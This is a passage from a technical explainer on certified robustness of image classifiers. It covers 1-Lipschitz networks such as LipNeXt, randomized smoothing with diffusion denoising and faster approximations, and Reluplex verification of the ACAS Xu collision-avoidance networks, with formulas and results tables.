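The third method trains the orthogonal matrix W directly, with an optimizer that keeps it orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to W, which generally destroys orthogonality. This optimizer instead removes the part of the gradient that would do so, then multiplies W by a small rotation.

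### Inside LipNeXt

LipNeXt uses the third method. Each update multiplies the weight matrix by exp(Δ), the matrix exponential of a matrix Δ whose transpose is −Δ. This exponential is always a rotation. It is the sum of an infinite series, I + Δ + Δ²/2 + Δ³/6 + …, and is slow to compute exactly. Hu and colleagues noticed that large models need small learning rates, which make Δ small enough for a few terms to suffice. They stop at the Δ² term if the norm of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, at the Δ³ term if it is below 0.25 and at the Δ⁴ term if it is below 1, and they compute the full exponential only for larger updates.

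Truncating the series introduces a small error. In two dimensions, a step with norm 0.05 lengthens every vector by about two parts in ten million. The errors accumulate because such steps always lengthen vectors. After each pass through the training data, LipNeXt therefore computes the singular values of each matrix and resets them all to 1.

Hu and colleagues also adapted Lookahead, a technique that steadies training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging a quarter turn clockwise with a quarter turn anticlockwise gives the zero matrix. LipNeXt instead returns to the earlier weights and applies half the rotation accumulated since then. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.4% without this step, and to 72.3% without resetting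 the singular values.

An image classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. To do this, LipNeXt shifts numbers between neighbouring positions, because attention has no global Lipschitz constant and orthogonal convolutions require a lot of computation. Each position in the image has a vector of numbers, called channels. The shift moves one sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down, while the remaining three quarters stay in place. Numbers that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Because the shift only reorders numbers, it preserves every l2 distance exactly.

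Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only when its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. For example, the squares of the weights in a kernel with weights 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1, but the convolution multiplies every pixel of a uniform image by 1.4. Scaling the kernel down to prevent this would make it shrink other patterns.

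A full LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

from its input X. Here S is the shift, R and M are trained orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position, b is a bias and σ is the activation function. Multiplying by R before the shift and by Rᵀ after it lets each block shift a different mixture of channels. The term p is a learned number for each position, which tells the network where in the image it is. With no shift at all, certified accuracy at 36/255 dropped from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also hurt, reducing it to 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then kept a record of where its information came from.

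The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, whereas ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs. Many earlier 1-Lipschitz networks used MaxMin, which sorts the channels in pairs. An absolute value can also sort a pair when combined with two rotations. For example, rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−2, 4)/√2, and taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives (3, 1). LipNeXt can learn these rotations because its activation functions already sit between orthogonal matrices.

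After the last block, LipNeXt summarizes each channel by its l2 norm over all positions. Changing a vector changes its l2 norm by at most the l2 norm of the change, so this pooling step is also 1-Lipschitz. A final layer turns the pooled values into class scores.

### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have certified radii close to zero, so training also has to increase its margins. For example, dividing all the network's scores by 1,000 leaves its predictions unchanged and keeps it 1-Lipschitz, but divides every certified radius by 1,000.

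Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, showed that certified accuracy can depend heavily on whether the loss rewards a large margin. They trained a single 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with a loss that first divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. When t was 0, the loss did not depend on the overall size of the scores, so it did not reward a large margin. Test accuracy was 93.2%, but certified accuracy at 36/255 was 0.0%. When t was 0.1, small scores raised the loss. Accuracy fell to 76.8%, and certified accuracy rose to 61.7%.

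The simplest suitable loss penalizes any shortfall of the margin below √2 × Lε, the amount needed to certify a chosen radius ε. A smoother alternative subtracts the same amount from the correct class's score and then applies cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, so the correct class must lead by more than that amount to stay ahead after the subtraction. LipNeXt uses a variant called EMMA, which adjusts this offset for each class and applies the full radius mainly to the competing class whose score is close to the correct one's. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the radius they tested.

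### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz classifiers on CIFAR-10. The "extra data" in the table consists of images that a diffusion model generated in the style of CIFAR-10. Cayley and AOL are earlier networks named after their parameterizations, and LiResNet and BRONet are the two strongest recent predecessors.

| Model | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
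|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83M | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
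| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size and without extra data, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than BRONet at all three radii, by 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Training on generated images helps more than the change in architecture, adding about 8 to 12 points for BRONet. A larger model mostly improves clean accuracy. With extra data, going from 256 to 512 million parameters added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Without extra data, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

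A standard network in Prach and Lampert's experiments reached 94% on CIFAR-10, so the largest LipNeXt gives up very little clean accuracy there. ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is much harder. The researchers trained separate models for the two radii:

| Model | Parameters | Extra data | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
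| BRONet | 86M | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Unconstrained ImageNet classifiers passed 80% accuracy years ago, more than 20 points above the better of the two LipNeXt models. Training for the larger radius lowers accuracy by another 16 points, and the resulting model certifies only a little over half of the images it classifies correctly. At 36/255, LipNeXt's lead over BRONet shrinks to half a point when BRONet uses extra data, although LipNeXt has over twenty times as many parameters.

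The radii are also visually small. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so an l2 radius of 1 allows every number to shift by about two thirds of a grey level, and a radius of 36/255 allows less than a tenth of a level. The guarantee also covers larger changes confined to a few pixels, but not a visible change across the whole image.

The stronger argument for LipNeXt is that its certified accuracy improves with width. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer model from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping after about 64 layers. Training is also fast. A pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. Part of the speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and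 colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz bound holds then depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

### What 1-Lipschitz layers can represent

Despite the lost accuracy, 1-Lipschitz functions can represent good classifiers. Dividing any classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that makes the same decisions. Constraining every layer separately is a stronger condition, and with the wrong activation function it excludes useful functions.

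Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that a plain ReLU network whose layers have spectral norm at most 1 cannot compute the absolute value |x|. The usual construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two layers of norm √2, and scaling both down to 1 gives |x|/2. More generally, such a network must be linear if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. This is because ReLU preserves the gradient's norm only while neurons are active, and a network whose neurons are always active is linear.

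Anil and colleagues' remedy was GroupSort, an activation function that sorts numbers within small groups. MaxMin is the version with groups of two. A MaxMin network can compute |x| by sorting the pair (x, −x) and keeping the larger number. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a bounded region. The proof limits the sum of the absolute weights in each row of the later matrices instead of their spectral norm. They left open whether the result also holds for spectral norms, which are easier to train with.

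ReLU works too if the layers have a different form. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) studies layers that compute x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which are 1-Lipschitz if τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖². For example, a layer with one input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2 computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. The paper proves that networks of such layers can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. A modified version needs only three more neurons per layer than there are inputs.

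A classifier with more than two classes has several outputs, and the theory of how well 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate functions is incomplete for that case. The multi-output networks of Murari and colleagues can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but their own Lipschitz constant may exceed 1, and the margin would then have to be divided by a larger, unknown number. Anil and colleagues settled the multi-output case for the l-infinity norm, but it appears to be open for l2, the norm used in LipNeXt's certificates.

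These theorems also give little indication of how large a network must be. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026) estimates the size for GroupSort networks. To approximate a function of q inputs to within ε, they need about ε^(−q/α) parameters, where α measures how smooth the function is. For α of at least 1, the Lipschitz bound doesn't grow as ε shrinks. If α = 2, halving the error takes four times as many parameters for a function of four inputs, but 2^1536 times as many for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, so the result gives no practical guidance for images.

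Prach and Lampert obtained 93.2% clean accuracy with a network made entirely of 1-Lipschitz layers. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network until it had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at radius 1. These networks could fit the training data with large margins, but the margins did not carry over to test images, where certified accuracy was much lower.

### The return on more data

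Prach and Lampert think the main shortage is training data. When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the subset's size added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255. At that rate, going from the full 50,000 images to about a million real ones should raise their accuracy from 62% to about 84%. The best 1-Lipschitz model they cite reached 78.1% with a million extra generated images. Their own models also gained less and less from generated images when the model size stayed fixed, and they suggest that the lower quality of these images may be partly responsible.

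They also constructed a problem in which robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One further coordinate is tiny, but its sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign alone and always be correct. A small perturbation erases it, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires training data that covers a large share of the possible combinations of 1s and −1s. The number of combinations doubles with each added coordinate.

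CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same property. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The last 2,560 account for only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on those alone got 85% of test images right. A 1-Lipschitz network had 9% certified accuracy on them, no better than guessing. Adding back the 16 strongest components raised the variance to 74% of the original. The standard network then reached 86%, and the 1-Lipschitz network only 35%.

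## Randomized smoothing of an ImageNet classifier

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier's robustness without knowledge of its weights or architecture. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no small perturbation of the input can change the result.

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proposed randomized smoothing as a certified defence and used it to build the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Their formula understated the radius within which the classifier's prediction is guaranteed not to change. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found the largest radius that a vote over noisy copies of the input can guarantee, and applied their result to ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier.

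### The radius and the half-space argument

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier, and let ε be a noise vector whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

Write p_A for the probability of the winning class. If p_A is above 1/2, g gives the same answer at every input within an l2 distance of less than

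R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 60% certifies a radius of 0.13, a vote of 90% certifies 0.64 and a vote of 99% certifies 1.16. A slightly larger radius is available when the losing votes are spread over many classes, but Cohen and colleagues found that most of them usually go to a single rival.

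To derive the formula, suppose an attacker moves the input by δ. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centred on x + δ, and g keeps its answer if f still returns class A on more than half of them. The proof assumes nothing about f except that the region where it returns A holds a share p_A of the original Gaussian. The worst case is the region that has this share of the original Gaussian and the smallest possible share of the shifted one.

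The ratio of the shifted density to the original density at z is exp(aδ·z + b), where a is positive and neither a nor b depends on z. The ratio therefore depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst region consists of the points with the lowest ratios, which lie farthest in the direction opposite δ, and includes just enough of them to hold a share p_A of the original distribution. This region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. This argument is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which finds the best test for telling two distributions apart.

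Moving the input by δ brings it closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖, and the share of votes for A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For any longer δ, the half-space is a base classifier with the same p_A whose majority vote changes, so p_A alone cannot justify a larger radius.

### Why the running example is exact

The running example returns the positive class whenever x is above 0.5. This region is a half-line, the one-dimensional version of a half-space, which is the worst case for the smoothing guarantee. With σ = 1, a noisy copy of x = 3 crosses the boundary only if the noise is below −2.5. This gives p_A = Φ(2.5) = 0.9938 and R = 2.5, which is the true robustness radius. Any other σ gives the same radius, because p_A changes to compensate. Smoothing also leaves the boundary in place, since more than half of the noisy copies are positive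 exactly when x is above 0.5. Cohen and colleagues prove both facts for every two-class linear classifier.

The best global Lipschitz bound certified only 0.5 at the same input, because it depends on the steepest slope of the score. Smoothing uses only the classifier's decisions, so the slope doesn't affect its certificate.

The smoothed radius is nevertheless a Lipschitz certificate for the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)), where p(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets class A. Later work cited by Cohen and colleagues showed that this function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. In a two-class problem, it is zero at the smoothed decision boundary, where p(x) = 1/2, so dividing its value by 1/σ gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again. In the running example with σ = 1, the function is x − 0.5, which has slope 1, so the radius equals the exact distance to the smoothed boundary.

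### The certificate belongs to the vote

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f, and the two can disagree. For example, suppose f takes a single number x and returns −1 when x is between −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 otherwise, and g is f smoothed with σ = 1. At x = 0, f returns −1, but only about 46% of the noisy copies fall in that interval, so g returns +1. This share is largest at x = 0, so g returns +1 everywhere and its robustness radius is infinite.

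The formula certifies a radius of only about 0.1 at x = 0, because p_A is 0.54. This bound is valid for g but extremely conservative. It gives no information about f, which classifies x = 0 differently from g and has a radius of 0.61 there. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the gap between the certified and true radii of g can be arbitrarily large.

A certified ResNet-50 is therefore a ResNet-50 plus a vote. Anyone who computes the certificate and then deploys the network alone has no guarantee.

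### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certification algorithm estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from that count, with an error probability α of 0.001.
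4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The first two steps use separate samples because the class that wins a small vote is likely to be overrepresented in that sample. The confidence bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is valid for every n. For any given input, the algorithm has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large for g.

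The bound costs some radius even when the formula is exact. The table shows what the algorithm would return for the running example at x = 3 with σ = 1, if the number of positive votes came out as close as possible to its average:

| Noisy copies | Positive votes | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius | Radius if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.911 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 994 | 0.982 | 2.10 | 2.46 |
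| 10,000 | 9,938 | 0.991 | 2.36 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 99,379 | 0.993 | 2.46 | 3.81 |

The last column gives the largest radius that n votes can certify. When all n votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), so the certified radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With 1,000 copies this cap is 2.46, so even a unanimous vote couldn't certify the true radius of 2.5. The cap rises very slowly with n. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

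Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer noisy copies of the image. For an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, the algorithm took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies and gave the right label for 65% of images. It abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

An attacker can also exploit abstention. Within the certified radius, the attacker cannot change g's answer but can move the input to a point where the top class has barely more than half of the votes, and there the prediction algorithm will often abstain. The guarantee protects against wrong answers, apart from the small error probability, but not against abstentions.

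### Results on ResNet-50

Each noisy image is very far from the original. At 224 × 224 pixels in colour, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97. A network trained on clean images has never seen anything like it and often fails. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each ResNet-50 on images with the same level of noise that they later used in the vote. They certified 500 test images:

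| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius, which with 100,000 copies is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. A summary table in the paper lists the 19% at radius 2 under σ = 0.5, but that radius is above the cap, and the detailed results list it under σ = 1. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy because it hides the object in the picture.

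In 2019 these were the best certified results on ImageNet by a wide margin. Lécuyer and colleagues had reached 16% at radius 0.5, and no other kind of certificate had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Having to train on noisy images lowers accuracy and prevents the use of existing networks. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues suggested removing the noise with a second network and then labeling the cleaned image with an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together serve as the base classifier, and the vote and its certificate stay the same. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 33% because their denoisers weren't good enough.

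*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, so they are trained to recover images from many levels of noise. At each step, the model takes as input an image multiplied by √a plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a depends on the step. To match the noise used in smoothing, the method picks the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √a. The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1, which gives a = 1/2.

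The diffusion model then runs only once per noisy copy, which gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. Running it step by step, as in image generation, produces sharper images but adds false details that can turn the object into something else. Training on many noise levels also helps. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier labelled 72.3% of images correctly after a standard diffusion model had cleaned them, but only 60.1% after a denoiser trained at that one noise level.

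On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, both already trained and publicly available. The table gives the best certified accuracy over the three noise levels:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best other method before diffusion | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
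| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The gain is 14 points at radius 0.5 and about 10 at radius 1. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, one earlier method is slightly ahead at radii 1.5 and 2 and much further ahead at 3, although they claim the best results for radii up to 2. They suspect that the diffusion model generates content that was not in the original image when the noise is very strong.

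Part of the gain also comes from data, since their classifier was trained on more images than its competitors. A CIFAR-10 experiment separates the two effects. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, below the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 63.8%.

Denoised images differ from the clean ones the classifier learned from, and later work tries to reduce the resulting harm. *DiffSmooth* (2023) denoises each image, then applies a second, local round of smoothing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) searches for the most damaging mismatches and trains on them. It reports the best certified accuracy and average certified radius so far for diffusion denoising. Even the 2022 result at radius 1 is far above the 22.4% that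 Hu and colleagues reached with LipNeXt, although LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take one pass through the network.

### The l-infinity radius shrinks with dimension

If each of d input values changes by at most r, the perturbation has an l2 norm of at most r√d, so an l2 certificate of radius R is also an l-infinity certificate of radius R/√d. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, but only 0.33/255 on ImageNet.

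Attacks on image classifiers often change each pixel by up to 8/255. Certifying an ImageNet classifier against such attacks would require an l2 radius of about 12.2. Even if 99.9% of the votes agreed, σ would have to be about 3.9, nearly four times the range from black to white.

Three papers from 2020 examined whether other kinds of noise work better. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) matches the shape of the noise to the norm. For inputs near the decision boundary, the best noise distribution has contours shaped like a Wulff crystal, a shape from physics that minimizes a crystal's surface energy. For the l1 norm, which sums the absolute changes, the crystal is a cube.

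Choosing the right noise shape doesn't remove the dependence on dimension. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved this for any noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel. Their worst-case classifier adds up all the pixels and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d. An attacker who shifts every pixel by r moves the sum by rd, so r only has to be around σ/√d to overcome the noise. For large d, the sum behaves like a Gaussian variable whatever the distribution of the noise in each pixel, so changing that distribution gains at most a constant factor at a given p_A. With uniform noise, the l-infinity radius shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/d.

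In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence and proved that any noise that guarantees a fixed l-infinity radius for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Gaussian noise followed by division by √d is therefore almost the best possible method. They concluded that in large enough images the noise will obscure the picture.

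That conclusion depends on what the extra pixels contain. Cohen and colleagues show that if an image has twice the resolution in each direction, a classifier can average each 2 × 2 block and tolerate twice the noise, which doubles the l2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the l-infinity radius stays the same. Extra resolution therefore does no harm when the noise can grow with it, but the l-infinity radius was already small at low resolution.

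All these limits apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same vote. A method that used more information about the network could in principle do better, but it would lose the main attraction of smoothing, that it needs no such information.

### The price of 100,000 votes

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card, so they tested only 500. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images at that rate would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Diffusion denoising adds a second large network. With it, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on a newer card, so 100,000 votes took two minutes per image.

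Some methods reduce sampling by stopping once the vote is clear or by drawing fewer samples for easy images. They keep the original guarantee but still need many noisy copies of each image. Several papers from 2026 replace most or all of the sampling with a prediction of its result.

RRISE trains a second network, the surrogate, to look at a clean image and predict how the vote would turn out. Park and colleagues first run the full vote on the training images to obtain examples. They then correct for overconfidence with conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses the errors on a held-out set to bound the error on a new input. For each held-out image, they subtract a sampled lower bound on the true vote share from the surrogate's prediction. An offset δ, chosen so that it exceeds nearly all these differences, then applies to every later image. If the surrogate predicts a share q,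 the certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(q − δ)

For example, with σ = 0.5, q = 0.97 and δ = 0.03, the radius is 0.78, compared with 0.94 without the correction. Because q can't exceed 1, the correction also sets its own cap on the certified radius, which is 1.88σ for δ = 0.03.

Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, with one pass per image instead of up to 10,000. The training votes require so much computation that the method yields a net saving only after about 100,000 images.

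RRISE's guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary sampling in two ways. First, ordinary sampling's 99.9% confidence holds separately for every input, while RRISE's confidence is an average over new images from the same source as the held-out set. The radii could therefore be consistently too large for some unusual kind of image, and an attacker's image doesn't come from that source. Second, the certificate describes the smoothed classifier, not the surrogate. If the radius at a clean image is positive, then with the stated confidence the surrogate's answer there matches the smoothed classifier's, and the smoothed classifier keeps that answer throughout the ball. The surrogate is an ordinary network whose own answer could change within the same ball.

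ProxC, the method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), deals with the attacked input directly. It approves or rejects each prediction with a quick test, such as whether the top score exceeds a threshold, and sets the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved after an attacker has changed their prediction. Only the clean images have to resemble the calibration data. To allow for the attack, ProxC uses the half-space formula in reverse. With σ = 0.5 and an attack of length 0.14, a 5% limit under attack requires a rate of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%, on noisy calibration images.

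In an ImageNet test at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of the predictions with 2,000 passes per image. ProxC accepted 56% with 51 passes, 50 of which were used to choose the label. A combined version, which runs the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an image, accepted 72% but needed 829 passes.

The 5% is a share of all inputs, including rejected ones, so if the test approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approvals could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the limit doesn't hold for any particular input, class or subgroup. If a rare class makes up 2% of the data, every approval in that class could be false without exceeding the limit. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate with an unlucky set can exceed it. This may be acceptable for someone who wants to limit the total number of errors, but it doesn't provide a certified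 radius for an individual image.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy passes with a calculation. They approximate the network near the input by a linear function, work out how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores, and convert the result into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Sampling from this distribution is very fast. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

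They describe these guarantees as formal, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real network's votes. That difference can be large. In the running example, the slope of the score is zero at x = 3, so the linear approximation predicts that input noise never changes the score. With σ = 1, the real network changes its decision on 0.6% of noisy copies, and those few votes limit the radius to 2.5. The method also adds some spread for uncertainty about the last layer's weights, but that spread is unrelated to the distance to the boundary.

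## Verifying the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Unlike randomized smoothing, which needs no access to a network's weights, formal verification uses all of them to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a region. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified the networks of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

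ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that total less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers.

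Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A proof also covers the inputs between the tested ones, some of which remain untested however many simulations engineers run.

### Ten properties

Reluplex checks a property by searching for an input that violates it. Apart from its ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can handle it. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function while it adjusts other variables. After repairing the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. If every case leads to a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds.

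| Situation | Required advice | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear" scores below a threshold | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same as 1 | "Clear" never scores worst | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching | not "clear" | proved on 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away | not "clear" | proved on 42 | 3.5 |
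| 5. Near intruder from the left | strong right | proved on 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | "clear" | proved on 1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | no strong turn | timed out on 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "clear" or weak left | violated on 1 | 11 |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right" | strong left | proved on 1 | 28 |
| 10. Far intruder, another network | "clear" | proved on 1 | 5.5 |

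The two kinds of violation had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the plan was to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

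Reluplex solved all eight simpler queries in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three within a four-hour limit.

### From yes or no to a radius

Katz and colleagues also picked five inputs to one network and tested whether any l-infinity perturbation of size up to δ could change the advice. For one input, Reluplex found counterexamples at δ = 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved that none exist at 0.025, so the robustness radius at that input lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

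Bisection narrows this range. The next query would use the midpoint, 0.0375. A proof would raise the lower end to 0.0375, and a counterexample would lower the upper end to 0.0375 or less. Five such queries would shrink the range's width to less than 0.001. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex in this way to find the minimum distances for MNIST digits.

The queries take longer as δ grows, because more neurons can switch between active and inactive. For another of the five inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and 4 hours at δ = 0.1.

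Bisection converges to the true radius only if the verifier is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". Bisection with an incomplete verifier still gives a certified radius, but it can be far smaller than the true one. Neither kind of verifier should prove a false property, but rounding errors can make this happen in practice, and Katz and colleagues did not rule them out.

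### Why complete verification can take so long

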